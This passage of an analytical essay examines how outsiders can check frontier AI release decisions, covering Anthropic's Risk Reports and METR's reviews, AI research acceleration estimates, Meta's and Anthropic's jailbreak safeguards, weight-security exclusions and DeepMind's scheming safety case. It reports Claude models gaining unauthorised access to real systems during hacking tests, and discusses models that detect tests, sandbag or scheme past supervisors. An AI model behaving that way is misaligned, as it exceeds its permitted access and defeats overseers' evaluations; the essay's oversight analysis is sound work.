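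The answer options were a more serious problem. Even if all 16 people had chosen the most reassuring one, a reader would know only that each put the chance between 0% and 50%. In the earlier example about precautions, safeguards were worth having if the chance of danger was above 0.6%, or above 25% if they were very expensive. No set of answers could have shown that the chance was below either figure. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

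METR also found the wording slanted. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and employees read at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The table with the key question described an L4's abilities as ones "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could have added to the bias. If five people misread the question in one direction, some of the other 11 may have misread it in the other, and Anthropic did not check. METR considered this a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

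Employees have an advantage over a test because they know what the job involves and have watched the model attempt parts of it. But people are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Anthropic staff's estimates of their own gains from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which means doing twice as much work.

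METR's broadest objection was to the question Anthropic had asked. An AI system that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up AI progress enormously even if people still chose the research direction. Such a system would not have replaced the researchers, so an accurate "no" to Anthropic's question would not rule out the danger. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for automated research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but that Anthropic needed to argue for it.

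METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Those months came after the February decision, so they can't have supported it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reacted to the survey with "Yikes". In the second part of that analysis, Mowshowitz thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

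### From triggers to Risk Reports

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its policy required it to write a case about the risks of misaligned goals only if a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic could no longer tell with confidence whether a model had crossed it, but avoided having to settle the question by writing much of the case anyway, in the sabotage report.

In October 2025, Anthropic finalised a pilot sabotage risk report on Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) as a practice example of the evidence and arguments it would need once a model crossed the threshold. An internal stress-testing team and METR reviewed the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

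Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic made this kind of document central to its policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, requires regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for its safety work. The policy still contains capability thresholds, but crossing one now mostly changes what Anthropic has to analyse and publish, and no longer automatically triggers a numbered set of safeguards.

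A sound argument about overall risk is more useful to someone reconstructing a decision than a doubtful "no", and Anthropic has to make that argument even when its tests are inconclusive. But a Risk Report requires the reader to judge the quality of a long argument, whereas with a fixed trigger the reader only had to check whether the model had crossed it and whether Anthropic had done what it promised.

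The reports also aren't timed to releases. The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5, so anyone studying that release had to start from its system card. But the report does cover "Model 2", which outsiders would otherwise have known nothing about. This model was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic used it only inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had no plans to release the model.

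In April 2026, Anthropic changed the policy to give its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, it revised the policy's threshold for novel weapons and the rules for updating a single model's risk assessment between reports.

### How the August report reaches "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August begins with misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with access to important systems pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues for its rating in eight claims:

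| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities (doing serious harm unnoticed) | Models are unlikely to have them |
| Misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Expected harm is low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in all situations | Very unlikely |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in some situations only | Expected harm is low |
| Safeguards against known or situational misalignment | Likely to prevent catastrophe in most cases |
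| Safeguards against unknown misalignment in all situations | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
| The list of threats considered | Sufficient |
| Misalignment that someone builds in deliberately | Risk is low |

This gives an outsider a much better starting point than a list of scores. A reader who has less confidence in the safeguards than Anthropic does can change that one judgment and see how it affects the conclusion.

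Several of the claims depend on other claims. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment in all situations is "very unlikely", based on four weaker findings. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones each support a judgment of "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its examination of how it trained these models each support only "somewhat unlikely".

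Weaker findings can add up to a strong one, provided they don't share a flaw. Suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of severe misalignment at 10%, and an alignment assessment would miss it one time in four. If the assessment finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.7%. But if a misaligned model can recognise a test and behave well during it, the assessment might miss the problem nine times out of ten, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 9%. The same model could also hide its covert capabilities, which would weaken the first claim in the table. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

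Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low". In April, it had already rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and believed it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. It also admitted to errors in its work that reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable models.

By August, the models were more capable, and Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If a developer's tests can't detect improvements, it has less reason to believe that a model lacks the skills to do harm unnoticed. Saturated tests can therefore raise the estimated risk even if the model behaves no worse.

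There was also new evidence about behaviour. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a fourth that the search had missed, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

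The incidents are relevant to Anthropic's claims about safeguards because the isolation failed and the fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months. They are weaker evidence that the models had bad intentions, since the models had been told the targets weren't real. Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents after the report's 15 July coverage date, so outsiders should be careful about assuming those incidents caused the higher rating.

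The two labels are also easy to confuse. Anthropic originally described the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card. It corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. Someone who had read only the original summary would have seen no change in August.

### Novel weapons and expert opinion

Anthropic has judged Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2, its higher weapons threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. However, it treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons.

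Novel weapons are especially hard to test for because there are no known correct answers. An expert can compare a model's instructions for growing a known virus with a published method, but can't check a design for something that has never existed without building it. Developers therefore use harmless substitutes, or ask experts to work with the model and judge its ideas. MCNAIR's review found that, for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mostly on the poor strategic and technical guidance the model gave in such exercises as evidence.

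That weakness is reassuring if an attacker would depend on the model for a plan, but less so if the attackers are specialists who already have a plan and want help with one difficult step. An expert's opinion is also harder for outsiders to use than a score. On OpenAI's prediction tasks for biology, readers can see that GPT-6 Astra got 0.40 where the indicative threshold was 0.60, but they can't tell from "the guidance was poor" how much better the guidance would have to be to raise concern.

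In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a series of negative judgments is good evidence that the next model will also be below the threshold, or close to it. A model that suddenly became able to combine known ideas into new threats would break that pattern, and experts could no longer judge it by the weaknesses they had found in its predecessors. Anthropic would have to find the new ability in the short period between training and release.

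### How fast is AI research going?

When tests of research tasks saturate, a developer can look instead at whether AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic added a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration in March 2025. The 2026 policy defined it as the point at which AI compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified in April that this meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

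A model can speed up employees' own work much more than it speeds up the development of new models. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. Suppose they were right, but half the time in a typical project is spent waiting for training runs. The project would then take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the time it used to, and research would go only about 1.8 times faster. The models may still not improve 1.8 times faster, since many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

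METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the effect. As summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

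That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and it was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later rise. After also looking at other evidence, most of the METR team settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

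This figure needs two adjustments before it can be compared with Anthropic's threshold. First, METR's baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's April wording of the threshold refers to 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in the later period, the acceleration measured against the older baseline would be greater than 1.9. Second, the threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, with hiring among the other causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would raise the rate to about 1.7 times METR's baseline. Because these adjustments move the figure in opposite directions, the result could be above or below 2.

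*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

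In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold at the time. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that by her reading the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". The difference between "plausibly crossed" and "crossed" may have practical consequences, because Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a significantly redacted Risk Report if a model it covers has crossed the threshold for automated research.

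Mowshowitz also points out that the estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Using public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not lastingly changed. The internal models make that much harder to believe, so outsiders who look only at releases are missing the most important evidence in this area.

Google reached a different conclusion about itself. FutureSearch notes that the Gemini 4 Argon model card lists Google's critical levels for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* describes the evidence, including that an internal capability index had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

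A steady index is good evidence against a dramatic acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI contributed little. If other sources of progress had slowed, help from AI might have kept the trend steady. In an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His claim is compatible with October's finding, but outsiders can't tell whether the facts had changed or only how they were described.

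OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two different measures of self-improvement. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months. The same twofold acceleration could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Whether the model reached High would depend on a comparison with an imaginary assistant, similar to the one Anthropic asked 16 of its employees to make.

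### What an outside reviewer adds

METR's terms have varied a great deal between its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports:

| Subject of the review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, February report | The survey questions and other private documents | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
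| AI research, August report, with the study of acceleration | Private report, internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for the study |

The misalignment review was the lightest of the three. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the report alone, without the wider access that Anthropic later gave METR. A reviewer working only from a report can find gaps in its argument but has to trust its evidence.

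With more access, METR could compare what Anthropic published with the information behind it. Nobody outside the company could otherwise have known that one survey respondent never answered the key question, or that Anthropic privately thought it might have passed a factor of 2. These discoveries did not overturn Anthropic's conclusion about risk, but they showed that the evidence was less clear-cut than the published summary suggested, which anyone reconstructing the decision needs to know.

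METR had access to evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic described its redactions in the November study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, though he agreed with many of the conclusions. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. It also warned that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it together. Experts outside Anthropic and METR might read that material differently, but they cannot see it. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

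The value of the reviews therefore depends on METR's independence. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies including Anthropic give it access and free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that refusing payment is not enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the task.

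METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but they don't address Gyges's other objection, which is about power. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. If Anthropic keeps a rating that METR thinks is wrong, METR can publish its disagreement but can't make Anthropic change the rating or delay a release.

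## When safeguards justify a release, can outsiders check them?

When a developer can't rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, its case for release depends on the claim that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, as Google argued for Gemini 4 Argon. METR could read Anthropic's private documents and interview its staff, but most outsiders have to judge safeguards from what the developer publishes.

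To check that claim, a reader first needs results from before and after the safeguards were added. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed why both are needed in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They gave four models public questions about hazardous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered only 45% of the questions correctly. The refusal rates alone would make o1 and Gemini look equally safe, although o1 would be more useful to anyone who got past its refusals.

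The reader also needs to know which attackers the developer had in mind and how hard its testers tried to bypass the safeguards. A filter that stops a casual user may not stop someone who spends a month trying. The developer also has to state how much remaining risk it would accept, because otherwise no test result can count as a failure.

### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

When Meta announced its new safety reports in April 2026, it promised they would include "the rationale behind our deployment decisions". The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, covers the model behind the Meta AI assistant. Meta concluded that Muse Spark was "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.

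Under Meta's policy, a deployment is high risk if it could substantially contribute to a listed threat scenario, such as a small group with little skill succeeding at complex biological work. Meta is inconsistent about whether the unprotected model meets this standard. In different passages, it says that the model "likely" reaches the high-risk category, that the model meets the threshold, and that it cannot rule out the model contributing to these scenarios. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), which covers a later model, clarifies that "reaching" the threshold means that Meta could not rule it out.

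The most direct evidence about the unprotected model comes from 44 tasks that Meta developed with the company Faculty. Each represents a step that would normally stop an attacker. Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned at least half of the available points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70%. Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as planning. (Meta's text gives 53% for biology, which is impossible with 16 tasks, but its chart has the 8.)

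These scores could be too low because the model had no tools or internet access. They could also be too high because a plan with one fatal error could still pass. Experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, so Meta left such "critical failures" out of the scoring. Meta doesn't specify how many enabling tasks make a model high risk.

Meta measured how often the protected product, Meta AI, refused dangerous prompts. It refused 98.0% of 501 biology prompts (about ten got through) and 99.4% of prompts in an internal set on chemical weapons. It also refused 86.7% of the virology questions that SecureBio had marked as ones to refuse, compared with 8.6% for GPT-5.4 and 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta AI was clearly more cautious than these competitors, but the comparison doesn't establish that it was cautious enough.

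Meta did not report how the protected product performed on the 44 tasks, so readers can't tell how much of the ability that made Muse Spark high risk was still available to users.

| Step in Meta's argument | What Meta published | Number or conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability without safeguards | Scores on the 44 tasks and on general science tests | Numbers |
| From ability to "high risk" | Performance was "sufficiently high" | Conclusion |
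| Refusal of direct requests | 86.7% to 99.4%, depending on the test | Numbers |
| Resistance to fixed attacks | At least 92.6% refusal in biology and 99.4% in chemistry | Numbers, but the pass mark is "substantial" refusal |
| Resistance to attackers who adapt | Possible future work | Neither |
| Detection of persistent misuse | A general description | Conclusion |
| Residual risk | "Moderate or lower" | Conclusion |

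The most serious gap is the lack of a test with adaptive attackers. Meta applied the same five standard attacks to every prompt, but a real attacker who is refused will try something else. In a separate test of Meta's general content rules, attackers that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. That test wasn't about weapons and left out the product's additional protections, so the figure for weapons requests to Meta AI may be far lower. But it shows that high refusal rates against fixed attacks may not hold against adaptive ones.

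Meta assumed an attacker who uses its app and has no access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It believed that Muse Spark "may show similar risks" for novel biological weapons, but it postponed a full assessment of these until it deploys the model more widely. It postponed the assessment because Meta AI gave outside developers no direct access to the model, which they would need to connect it to specialised biological software. This restriction reduces the risk, but Meta still released the model without measuring that risk.

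Meta is more open than Google about who decided. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk made the key decisions about thresholds, and legal, policy, risk and compliance staff reviewed them. The same two people oversee and conduct the risk management, so the report doesn't describe an independent internal check on their judgment.

In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covered a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. Meta again could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology, and relied on the safeguards it had validated for the first model. A stronger model can pose more risk at the same refusal rate, because each answer that gets through may be more useful. In April, Meta had judged the hacking risk acceptable because Muse Spark completed none of ten multi-stage attacks. By July, it could no longer rule out high risk in hacking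 for Muse Spark 1.1, so its judgment that the risk was acceptable also came to depend on safeguards.

### How Anthropic argued that ASL-3 was enough

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has two parts, one for misuse of the deployed model and one for theft of its weights. The first requires Anthropic to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of the internal assessment for Claude Opus 4, contains the detailed argument that Anthropic met this requirement.

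Anthropic set no numerical target because it thought nobody could ground an estimate of the risk in real-world statistics. It interpreted the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to a weapon, and rejected stricter readings that would require it to block every route or stop every attack. Anthropic was interpreting its own standard in the same document where it claimed to meet it. But it gave its reasons, so a reader who prefers a stricter reading can see where the argument would fail.

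The argument assumes that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers that checked both requests and answers. It also monitored conversations afterwards, paid people to report jailbreaks, and prepared to retrain the classifiers when someone found one.

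In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. That is not much time for an attacker with months to spare, but the four were skilled, and a grader told them when their answers were good enough, which a real attacker would have to judge alone.

The challenge is also indirect evidence about Opus 4. Its questions concerned chemical weapons, but according to Anthropic's activation report, the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. The deployed classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

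Anthropic partly filled this gap with automated tests. The near-final classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had previously extracted substantial detail. An older system, in which thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1%, so the share getting through fell by about three-quarters. This is good evidence that the new classifiers handled known attacks better, but weaker evidence about attacks not yet invented.

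Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Across the eight questions, the successful answers in the challenge earned about 69% as many points for detail as answers from an unprotected model. But participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, which Anthropic acknowledges probably explains much of the difference.

The closest thing to an estimate of residual risk is a forecast that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Over a 60-day project, that could mean 6 to 12 days of access. If those days were scattered, an attacker would keep losing access, but a single stretch of 12 days might be long enough to ask dozens of questions. Anthropic doesn't explain why this level is acceptable or set a level at which it would withdraw the model. It committed its Responsible Scaling Officer to investigate any change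 that could seriously weaken the argument, and to act within 30 days.

Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against an attacker who needs only a little help, or who takes a route to a weapon that Anthropic did not focus on. It considers both cases less likely, but keeps the details of its threat models internal. Outsiders can therefore examine how well the classifiers performed, but they have to trust Anthropic's judgment that it aimed them at the right threats.

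### The late change to the security standard

Anyone who stole Opus 4's weights could run the model without the classifiers. The security half of ASL-3 therefore requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. The activation report describes more than 100 new controls, including a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. At one gigabyte an hour, for example, a one-terabyte file would take about six weeks to copy out, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

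Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside its planned range of 5–10%. This measures effort rather than how well the security works. Anthropic mentions outside audits and simulated attacks but doesn't report how often the simulated attackers succeeded, so no published measurement supports its claim of being "highly protected". The company said it was "not declaring that we have achieved total assurance".

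The standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad state-sponsored campaigns. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten of the most capable non-state groups. On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The previous version had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change excluded the people with the easiest route to the weights, though Anthropic called it "a minor revision" to a footnote.

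Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the weapons threat at this level involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but a single insider who published the weights could also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't fix that by retraining a classifier. The safeguards report considers the possibility of stolen weights becoming widely available, but judges it unlikely because theft is difficult and Anthropic would probably notice and get the copy shut down.

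Later that year, the change became central to a dispute over whether Anthropic was meeting the standard. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their data centres. Habryka argued that a corporate espionage team could probably extract the weights if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it. The policy lists such teams as attackers Anthropic must resist.

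Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee argued that "insider" naturally includes people at partner companies with authorised access, and doubted these companies would attempt such a theft. Habryka objected that this reading could expand the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. But the employee thought few people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

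The policy's wording favours Habryka's reading, since the footnote that defines insiders is attached to the phrase "internal employees". But the wording only settles which attackers Anthropic promised to resist. Whether a cloud company could take the weights depends on technical protections that Anthropic would not discuss. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. The Anthropic employee agreed to push for clearer wording in the next version.

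### An outside review of a safety case

Google DeepMind published a more formal argument, a safety case, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). Its premises are that a scheming model would need both an awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The argument is mainly about inability, but it also relies on a safeguard, because the model would need that much stealth only if people were supervising it well.

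In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported the findings of six outside reviewers. Each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case using Assurance 2.0, a safety-engineering method for assessing such arguments. Each reviewer first read the case alone. The team then checked its logic, mapped ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's natural bias towards its own case. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but there was no extended exchange.

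The reviewers didn't know whether the case had informed the deployment decision or was only research. They also had no definition of "severe harm", so they adopted their own, which included losses above $1 billion. The case covered "internal deployment", but didn't make clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also lacked a description of the whole system, including the model's tools and the people overseeing it.

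The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required any stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update easily exceeds it. A scheming model would still have to get a harmful change past its supervisors, so it might still need stealth. But the accidents show that one approved change can be enough, which undermines the claim that only a top expert in stealth could do severe harm.

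On the second premise, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They judged that two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful evidence for Google DeepMind's conclusion and two provided weak evidence against it. Google DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly. The company had listed several weaknesses in its own argument, but it did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

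These standards are demanding for a document that may have been a research exercise. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument explicitly, and put the gaps down to the state of the field rather than to one company.

The review's first recommendation on content is to name the decision the safety case is meant to support. Readers need this to judge the evidence, because evidence that justifies letting ten researchers use a model in isolation may not justify letting it change the code of Google Search. The developer should also state the exact version of the model, how people will use it, what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and what changes would invalidate the case. For each hazard, it should set a target for acceptable risk and estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. If it can't publish something, it should acknowledge that the material exists, explain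 its role, and show it to trusted reviewers.

Meta meets the first recommendation, since it defends releasing Muse Spark inside Meta AI and promises further reports for substantially different deployments. Anthropic's safeguards report supports a narrower decision, that the protections met the ASL-3 standard, and leaves open whether meeting that standard was enough to justify the release. Neither company set the numerical risk targets that the reviewers want.

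Reviews like this one would also need to be faster. The reviewers took three months to produce a first response, while Meta published reports on three Muse Spark models between 28 April and 9 July.

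## What does the law require developers to explain?

Developers first published safety evidence voluntarily or because they had promised to. The EU and California have since made parts of this compulsory through three duties that are easy to confuse. The developer of Heron, the invented model, can meet a duty to publish results by disclosing that Heron scored 70 and that its filter blocks 98% of test requests. It can meet a duty to follow its own framework by doing whatever its policy promised for a model like Heron. Only a duty to justify the decision would require it to explain why a 10% chance of success per determined attacker is acceptable.

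### The AI Act and its voluntary Code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not specify what an adequate risk assessment looks like.

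The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, provides the detail. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial online edition of the text. A company can sign the Code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate.

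Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta's reports on Muse Spark therefore don't have to follow the Code, but Meta still has to satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act.

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks, while the commitment to adopt a framework comes from the Code. News coverage sometimes misses this distinction. For example, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, writes that the Act makes a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mandatory.

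These obligations began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Most of the decisions of spring and summer 2025, including those on Claude Opus 4, o3 and ChatGPT agent, therefore came before any legal duty to explain them. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is dated one day before the obligations began.

### What a signatory has to justify

Under Commitment 4 of the safety and security chapter, signatories must specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. For the main risks, Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A signatory therefore can't wait until a model reaches one tier before defining the next, as critics accused Anthropic of doing with ASL-4. Some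 current thresholds also fall short of being measurable, such as OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which has no unit of measurement.

The signatory must apply the criteria with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, safeguards that fail and improvements in the model after testing. Suppose Heron's developer has set the start of a dangerous tier at 80 on its troubleshooting test, and Heron scored 70. If better elicitation has typically added 8 points to such scores, and new tools might add another 5 before the next assessment, the developer should plan for a score of 83, which is within the dangerous tier.

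Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Together with the margin, this requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. But the Code lets the signatory choose its own risk limit and the size of the margin, both of which it must justify.

The justification goes into the Model Report, which Commitment 7 requires before a model goes on the market. Measure 7.2, on the reasons for proceeding, covers three matters:

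| What the Model Report must contain | What it would mean for Heron |
|---|---|
| A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins | Why a 10% chance per determined attacker is low enough |
| Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | For example, a public jailbreak that gets past the filter, or a way to open unlimited accounts |
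| How the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders contributed | Who approved the release, and whether an outside tester's findings influenced the decision |

Google left most of these steps unexplained for Gemini 3 Pro. The requirement on foreseeable conditions is weaker than what Reed and colleagues wanted, because a signatory could satisfy it by listing later events, such as a new jailbreak, without stating what score would have stopped the release.

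Signatories must also include in the Model Report at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the regulator can interpret the scores independently. The public rarely gets this kind of evidence.

### Who can read the reasons?

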